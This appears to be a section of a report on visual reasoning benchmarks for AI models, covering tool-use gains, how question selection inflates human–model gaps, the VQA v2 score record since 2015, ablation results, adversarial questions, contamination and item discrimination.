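| Program and model | Single answer | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 30.8% | 51.3% |
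| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2% | 57.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 54.4% | 59.3% |

Claude Code raised Opus 5's score by two thirds, but used 12 to 14 times the usual amount of reasoning text. Guo and colleagues describe the gains from tools as modest, which is fair for Codex but not for Claude Code. The best result is still more than 30 points below the human score.

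Tools helped when the evidence was visible but easy to miss. In a 20-minute film, a man approaches a couple in a theatre box. GPT-6 Astra first answered that he did so because he had noticed the woman looking at him through opera glasses. With tools, it laid out frames in a grid with the times marked, enlarged a few seconds of the film and found that she had dropped her handkerchief.

Tools did not help with depth. Across the four models, most kinds of perception error fell by about a fifth with tools, but the number of cases in which a model assumed that two things overlapping in the picture were lined up in space went from 102 to 101. Enlarging a photograph adds no information about depth. One question asks where a hanging light bulb would land, relative to a bald man below it, if it fell. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered "behind him" without tools. With tools, it measured the pixel positions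 of the bulb and the head, drew a vertical line between them and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It had noted that the bulb might be hanging further back, but dismissed the idea.

Longer reasoning gave uneven gains. Between its lowest and highest settings, GPT-6 Astra improved by 8 to 16 points in each of the four areas, while Gemini 3.8 Flash improved by at most six and got slightly worse in one. Guo and colleagues stress that GPT-6 Astra's score on questions about past events dropped by 14 points between two of the higher settings. With only 50 such questions, that is a difference of seven answers, which may be due to chance.

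### When test makers keep what models fail

The gap between people's scores and a model's depends on how the questions were chosen. Suppose a test maker writes 1,000 questions. People get 95% right, a model gets 90% right, and their mistakes are independent, so the gap is five points. If the test maker keeps only the 100 questions the model got wrong, people still score 95% but the model scores zero. The gap is then 95 points, even though neither the people nor the model has changed.

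The model's score on a second attempt depends on why it failed the first time. If its mistakes were random slips, it will get about 90 of the 100 questions right, and so will any equally good model. If it fails the same questions every time, it will score zero again. Real failures are a mixture of the two, so scores on a test of this kind can rise quickly at first without any improvement in the models.

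The benchmarks in this section differ on this point:

| Benchmark | How the builders chose questions |
|---|---|
| BLINK | By type of task, mostly from existing datasets |
| BlindTest | By type of task, with images drawn by a program |
| ZeroBench | Dropped questions that strong models could answer |
| BabyVision | By type of task, with no described filter for model failure |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | By the three rules, with no described filter for model failure |
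| Humanity's First Exam | Kept a question only if a model failed it at least once |

ZeroBench's first score of zero therefore results from its design and is weak evidence of how far the models were behind people. The last and newest test in the table comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper from November. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected elementary tasks in text and images, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They asked five models each candidate question four times and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also required a failure to have "shock value", meaning that it would seem absurd in such a capable model.

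This is a much weaker filter than ZeroBench's. If every model got a question wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 answers would be 64%. The filter mainly removes questions that all five models almost never miss, so it has little effect on scores. The five best models in the paper got 96–98% right on single attempts.

Test makers can also select for weaknesses without looking at any model's answers, by choosing types of task where they expect a gap between people and models. HSS excludes expertise and calculation, which are strengths of current models, and its rule against pure perception excludes the simple recognition questions that models now answer well. BabyVision leaves out text and cultural knowledge. These choices are sensible for finding weaknesses, but they mean that GPT-6 Astra's score of 53.6% covers only the kinds of question the rules allow, not all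 the visual questions that people find easy.

### How fast the gaps close

Gaps of similar size between models and people have closed at very different speeds. The best model was 33 points behind people on MMMU in 2023 and on CharXiv's reasoning questions in 2024. The MMMU gap had shrunk to four points by August 2025, and the CharXiv gap had closed by the end of that year. But on VLMBias's images of animals with an extra leg, GPT-5 did barely better than the models of early 2025.

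HSS is too new to have much of a history, but the HSS paper reports scores for several versions of the same models, all from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 scored 23.5%, 30.5% and 44.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.0%, 31.2% and 46.6%. The scores of Google's Flash models rose more slowly, from 32.6% for version 3.5 to 41.6% for version 3.8. The benchmark came out in October, so none of these models can have trained on the published questions before the test, and the gains are unlikely to come from leaked answers. Later models could have trained on the questions.

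On Humanity's First Exam, the best models got nearly everything right once, but the top five averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions of a task correctly on repeated attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

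### A missing ability or leftover failures

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to models lacking the basic visual skills that people acquire before they learn to speak. They think good exam results hide this. Several findings fit that interpretation. Models from different companies make the same mistakes on the same questions. Their errors about depth persisted despite both enlargement and extra computation. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of its time, could not follow a single tangled line that every adult followed.

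The other reading is that these are the leftover failures of systems that are improving fast. Gemini 3 Pro followed 83% of the tangled lines while most other models scored near zero. It is the same general kind of system as the others, so such a model can learn whatever they lacked. The VLMBias results on animals with an extra leg also support this reading. Training a small model to count helped it greatly, and at least one model had the visual information but failed to use it, which seems easier to fix than an inability to perceive it.

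*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that both sides may be assuming too much if they rank all minds on a single scale of intelligence. It says that even a very capable system will sometimes fail at something obvious, and that alone doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence. Success on one kind of task doesn't show broad ability either.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If models lack a basic ability, training on one type of puzzle should help little with the next, and each new set of easy questions should show a gap about as wide as the last. If the failures are leftovers, the gap should start narrower with each new set. The results so far lean towards the first prediction. The best model was 44 points behind people on BLINK in 2024, 44 points behind on BabyVision in January 2026 and 40 points behind on HSS in October. But the test makers were looking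 for gaps each time, and the questions got harder, from comparing the depth of two points to inferring why a stranger stopped running. A fairer comparison would draw new questions by the same rules every year, regardless of what current models get wrong. None of these benchmarks has yet been repeated that way.

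## How scores rose over time and what moved them

VQA v2 is the closest thing the field has to a fixed test. Its questions and scoring rule come from the 2015 dataset, its photographs haven't changed since its release in 2017, and the answers to its official test questions are still secret. The best score on the VQA dataset rose from 58% in 2015 to almost 88% in 2024.

### The record from 2015 to 2024

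The table below gives VQA accuracy in percent, taken from papers and public leaderboards. An asterisk marks scores from test-dev, the part of the test researchers use while developing a model. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that won the 2017 VQA Challenge and lists its rivals' scores. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of the 2020 winner. The other scores come from HyperAI's *Visual Question Answering On Vqa V1 Test Std* and *Visual Question Answering On Vqa V2 Test Std*, and Codesota's *VQA v2.0*.

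| Year | System | Dataset | Score | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Baseline of Agrawal and colleagues | v1 | 58.16 | One list of numbers for the photograph and one for the question |
| 2016 | HieCoAtt | v1 | 62.1 | Attention to parts of the image |
| 2016 | MCB, challenge winner | v2 | 62.27 | Attention, and a richer way of combining image and question |
| 2017 | Challenge winner | v2 | 70.34 | Features of detected objects, and 30 networks voting |
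| 2018 | Challenge winner | v2 | 72.41 | A tuned version of the 2017 design |
| 2020 | MoViE+MCAN | v2 | 73.58* | Stronger image features and deeper attention |
| 2021 | SimVLM | v2 | 80.34 | Pretraining on a very large collection of images and text from the web |
| 2022 | BEiT-3 | v2 | 84.03 | One large network pretrained on images, text and pairs of the two |
| 2024 | Qwen2-VL-72B | v2 | 87.6* | A general-purpose model built on a large language model |

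The switch to VQA v2 hides part of the early progress. On that dataset, the 2015 baseline scored 54.22%, eight points below MCB.

Progress was slow between 2018 and 2020. OpenCodePapers' *visual question answering on vqa v2 test std* lists 70.4%, 70.9% and 71.49% for models from May 2018, June 2019 and February 2020. All three are below the 2018 challenge winner's score, probably because challenge entries usually combine many networks. Scores then rose by about ten points in two years, as researchers began to pretrain much larger networks on much more data. Alibaba's AliceMind team won the 2021 challenge, the last in a series that began in 2016, according to VQA's *Visual Question Answering Workshop* (2021). Some of its members later built mPLUG, which scored 83.62% in 2022.

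### Passing the human score

Whether these models outscored people depends on which human score is used. People scored 83.30% on VQA v1. On VQA v2, Sheng and colleagues report human scores of 80.78% on test-dev and 84.73% on the validation questions. BEiT-3's 84.03% is between the two. Qwen2-VL's 87.6% is above both, but VQA accuracy favours a system that always gives the most common wording, which no individual annotator does.

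The rule also keeps the highest possible score below 100%, because on some questions the annotators' answers varied too much for any answer to earn full marks. Some of the 12 points that Qwen2-VL lacks are therefore impossible for any system to earn.

In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues estimated that the best model performed like a child of 4.74 years. The estimate shows how misleading a human equivalent can be, because they based it on the ages that paid workers thought each question required and never tested any children. They warned that the ages were perceptions and that the order of the question types mattered more than the numbers.

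In the paper's own results, the model scored 61.07% on questions that workers thought a child of three or four could answer, and 47.83% on those they thought needed an adult. A real four-year-old would presumably show a much larger gap, so the model's performance did not resemble a child's of that age. A simpler version of the model scored 81% on sport questions, which workers thought required an average age of eight, but only 44% on colour questions, for which the average was under seven.

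The method also gives absurd results for people. Adults who score 83% would come out at about seven and a half.

### What each change was worth

The 2017 winners ran the most systematic test of what raised scores in the early years. They changed one part of their model at a time and retrained it, using more than 3,000 hours of processor time. The table shows the gain from each choice in points of VQA accuracy. All figures are for a single network on the validation questions, except the last, which is for the official test.

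| Change | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of detected objects instead of a grid over the image | 59.35 | 63.15 | 3.80 |
| Training on all the annotators' answers instead of one per question | 60.47 | 63.15 | 2.68 |
| A different formula inside the network's layers | 61.63 | 63.15 | 1.52 |
| Word representations learned from other text | 62.28 | 63.15 | 0.87 |
| Processing 512 questions at a time in training instead of 128 | 62.38 | 63.15 | 0.77 |
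| About 485,000 extra training questions | 62.48 | 63.15 | 0.67 |
| 30 networks voting instead of one | 65.67 | 70.34 | 4.67 |

The largest gain came from averaging the outputs of many copies of the same network, which makes the answers more reliable but gives the system no new ability. Changing the number of questions processed at a time during training raised scores more than adding 485,000 training questions did. Teney and colleagues found that the effect of one change often depended on the others, so the gains can't simply be added together.

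Better image features account for the largest gain within a single network, and there is good evidence that they helped the model use the image. The researchers measured how often the model answered correctly for both photographs in a balanced pair, which a system can't do from the question alone. With one list of numbers for the whole photograph, the model got 25.9% of the pairs right. A grid of features raised this to 29.5%, and features of 36 detected objects raised it to 34.2%. The winners regarded their score of about 35% on this stricter measure as more representative of the state of the field than the 70% that won the challenge.

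The evidence for current models is thinner and suggests that the image encoder can't be judged in isolation. In the 2025 experiment on MMVP, retraining LLaVA-1.5's encoder barely helped until the language part also learned to use the new features. An experiment that replaces only the encoder may therefore underestimate how much the new one could contribute.

A stronger language model did not help much with guessing VQA v2 answers from the question alone. The question-only model that Goyal and colleagues built with a recurrent network scored 44.26% on the official test. In 2021, Sheng and colleagues trained BERT, a far more capable language model, on the questions alone and got 43.59%. The best scores on the benchmark rose by more than ten points in the same period, so better guessing can't explain the rise. Language models may still have helped by making better use of the image encoder's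 output.

The language model matters more on newer benchmarks, which require more knowledge. In the 2026 experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, adding text search raised most scores although the model and the images stayed the same. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* makes the related point that a strong language model can hide improvements in the image encoder. If one model gets a better encoder and another gets a better language model, a benchmark with many guessable questions will favour the second.

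**More data and larger networks.** In the 2017 experiments, accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data. A model trained on a tenth of the questions already did reasonably well, and using all of them added little. Later models got around this limit by learning from images and text unrelated to the benchmark. It is hard to tell how much of their ten-point gain came from the data, because their networks also grew. The larger version of X2-VLM scored 81.8% against 80.2% for the smaller one, and the larger version of an earlier model, UNITER, scored 73.58% against 70.67%. Size alone added two or three points in these cases, much less than the full gain.

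**Learning the annotators' habits.** The second row of the table is the clearest measurement of this cause. Earlier models were trained as if each question had one right answer. The 2017 winner was trained to predict the credit each possible answer would earn, so if some annotators wrote "couch" and others "sofa", it learned how much credit each word would get. This is useful because both words are right, but it also trains the model directly on the marking rule. Some of the 2.68 points may come from a technical difference between the two training methods. When the winning team kept the new method and replaced only the partial credits with plain right or wrong, a simplified version of the model lost one to two points.

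People also gave a narrow range of answers. A version limited to 278 possible answers scored 59.59%, less than four points below the version with 3,129.

### New questions about the same kind of photograph

Models that had learned to answer questions about everyday photographs in general should also do well on questions from new writers. Sheng and colleagues tested this by having paid workers question the 2020 challenge winner about COCO photographs until it made a mistake. The workers needed about five tries and three to four minutes for each confirmed mistake. Other workers checked that the model was wrong and that the question could be answered from the image, and ten more people then answered each question. The resulting benchmark, AdVQA, has 46,807 questions.

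| System | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 89.01 |
| The model that workers questioned | 73.58 | 13.89 |
| The same design, trained again | 69.81 | 30.02 |
| UNITER, larger version | 73.58 | 29.66 |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.66 | 36.57 |
| BERT, question only | 43.59 | 30.24 |

People did better on the new questions than on the old ones, perhaps because the writers had to be specific enough to show that the model was wrong. Most models that used the image did no better than BERT without it. M4C did best because many of the new questions involve text in the image, although it scored below several of the other models on VQA v2. VQA v2 scores gave little indication of how important reading text was.

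The drop overstates how weak the models were, since the writers of AdVQA's questions kept only those that a strong model had answered wrongly. That model scored lowest for this reason, and retraining the same design more than doubled its score. The other models were not used to select questions but still scored only around 30%, partly because their lists of possible answers did not include "unanswerable", the most common answer to questions that did not call for yes, no or a number. Training two of the models further on a separate set of AdVQA questions raised their scores by six to eight points, so some of the gap came from unfamiliar kinds of question.

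### Contamination and the wear on a public test

A public test loses value even if nobody cheats, because researchers choose between versions of a model by their scores on it. The organisers of the first VQA Challenge therefore limited each user to one submission a day and five in total on the official test, allowed ten a day on test-dev, and banned extra accounts (VQA, 2016). Entrants also had to declare any outside data they had used.

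Reporting only the best score from several versions of a model inflates results most on small tests. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions that make their mistakes independently, the best score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true score. For a model that scores 80%, that is about 1.8 points on the 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro, but under half a point on a test of about 61,000 questions, roughly the size of each part of the official VQA v1 test. Versions of one model share most of their mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but it can still exceed the differences between leading models.

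Contamination does more damage because it doesn't shrink as the test grows. Suppose a model would answer a share *s* of the questions correctly without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a share *c* of them, chosen at random. Its score is

score = *s* + *c*(1 − *s*)

If models have memorised a quarter of the answers, one that would otherwise score 40% gets 55%, and one that would otherwise score 80% gets 85%. Contamination therefore raises the scores of weak models most and makes models look more closely matched than they are.

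VQA v2 has some protection against contamination because its test answers are secret, though its training and validation answers have been public for years. Many newer benchmarks publish all their answers, which may end up in the web data used to train models. The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind after a model has finished training. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, includes such a check for ExploitBench, a computer security benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On a new version built from software flaws of the previous three months, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the new flaws may be harder to exploit, but the original scores were a poor guide to how the models would do on new material.

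Most evidence that models have memorised visual benchmark questions is indirect. For example, weaker models may answer a question correctly more often than stronger ones because they have memorised it, but poorly worded prompts and misleading clues in the text can cause the same pattern.

### Saturation and item discrimination

Yuan and colleagues measured saturation question by question. They gave all 23,250 questions in their collection, with the images, to 12 models, from small, cheap ones to the leading ones. Average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the questions. Such questions hardly separate the models. If they make up half of a test, a ten-point gap between two models on the other half becomes a gap of only about five points overall, which can be hard to tell from chance. Removing these high-accuracy questions cut 74% of the questions in CountBench, a counting test, that had passed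 the check for guessable answers, but none of those in ZeroBench. CLEVR was saturated within about a year of its release.

A question that every model gets wrong doesn't help compare them. In the same collection, all 12 models got 695 questions wrong every time, and people found that 27.8% of these were faulty. The rest may become useful as models improve.

The statistical term for a question's power to separate strong models from weak ones is *item discrimination*. DatologyAI measures it with the point-biserial correlation, which compares success on one question with overall ability:

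*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *M*₁ is the average overall score of the models that got the question right, *M*₀ is the average for those that got it wrong, *s* is the standard deviation of the overall scores, and *p* is the share of models that got it right. Suppose six models have overall scores of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. If only the top three get a question right, *M*₁ is 60, *M*₀ is 30 and *r* is about 0.88. If only the bottom two get it right, *r* is about −0.83, a sign that the question is flawed. If all six get it right, the question doesn't separate them.

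DatologyAI calculated *r* for each question from the answers of its 27 small models, ranked the questions by it and added up the values. The best 40% of the questions held about 90% of the total, compared with about 40% for a random selection of the same size. For document questions, the running total peaked at 75% of the questions and then fell, because the last quarter included questions on which weaker models did better. Using only the best questions made testing 13 times faster on average. The speedup matters because the developers of the open model OLMo 3 reportedly spent nearly 20% of their computing budget for the final stages of training on evaluation.

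The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the questions were selected using results from the same 27 models used to calculate the correlations. Picking the questions with the highest values was bound to produce a high total. A stricter test would use other models. Discrimination also depends on which models take the test. A question that separates small models may be trivial for the leading ones, and questions that only future models can solve have no discrimination now. DatologyAI therefore reserved up to 20% of its shorter benchmark for checked questions that all 27 models had failed.

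High discrimination doesn't show that a question tests vision, because a question about an obscure fact can separate strong models from weak ones just as well as one about a small detail in the image. DatologyAI reduces this problem by first removing guessable questions and then calculating models' ability separately for each of nine skills, such as counting or reading charts.

### What the leading developers report now

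The developers' latest announcements no longer report these scores. The tables in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra omit VQA v2, MMMU, MMMU-Pro and CharXiv. OpenAI had reported MMMU for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 88.7% on CharXiv's reasoning questions for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The CharXiv score was already well above the 80.5% that people scored, so further gains would have shown little.

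The newer tables include tasks that require a model to do something with what it sees. In ScreenSpot-Pro, it must find a given button or icon in a screenshot. In OSWorld 2.0, it must complete tasks on a computer, and in BenchCAD, it must write code that reproduces a mechanical part. The last row of the table below gives scores for transcribing printed string quartet music, where 1 is a perfect copy.

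| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 92.7% | 76.9% | 87.3% (Fable 5) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
| BenchCAD | 95.9% | 83.3% | 84.3% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenScore String Quartets | 0.84 | 0.19 | – |

The music result is probably the best evidence in the table that vision improved, because transcription depends mainly on reading the notes, while the music question in MMMU also required knowing music theory. OSWorld mixes vision with planning and knowledge of software, so a higher score there could come from any of them. ScreenSpot-Pro and BenchCAD are close to saturation, at least for OpenAI's model.

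Anthropic has favoured benchmarks that use documents and charts. Its Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 29.8% on GDP.pdf, a test on dense professional documents, and 57.9% on OfficeQA Pro, according to Agentpedia. On GDP.pdf, GPT-5.5 scored 24.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.7%. The technical report for the same generation of models also covered CharXiv's reasoning questions, which OpenAI's tables no longer included. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, lists vision among the areas in which the new models improved.

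Google was still reporting MMMU-Pro results in February 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own comparisons of models, also included the benchmark in its tests of Claude Opus 5, which came first.

Developers choose which benchmark results to publish, which affects who appears to be ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of the four models on GDP.pdf but first of the 27 that Yuan and colleagues tested on their cleaned collection, with 66.8%. OpenAI's announcement gives no Gemini score for any of the four visual tasks above, and no single Claude model has a score on all of them.
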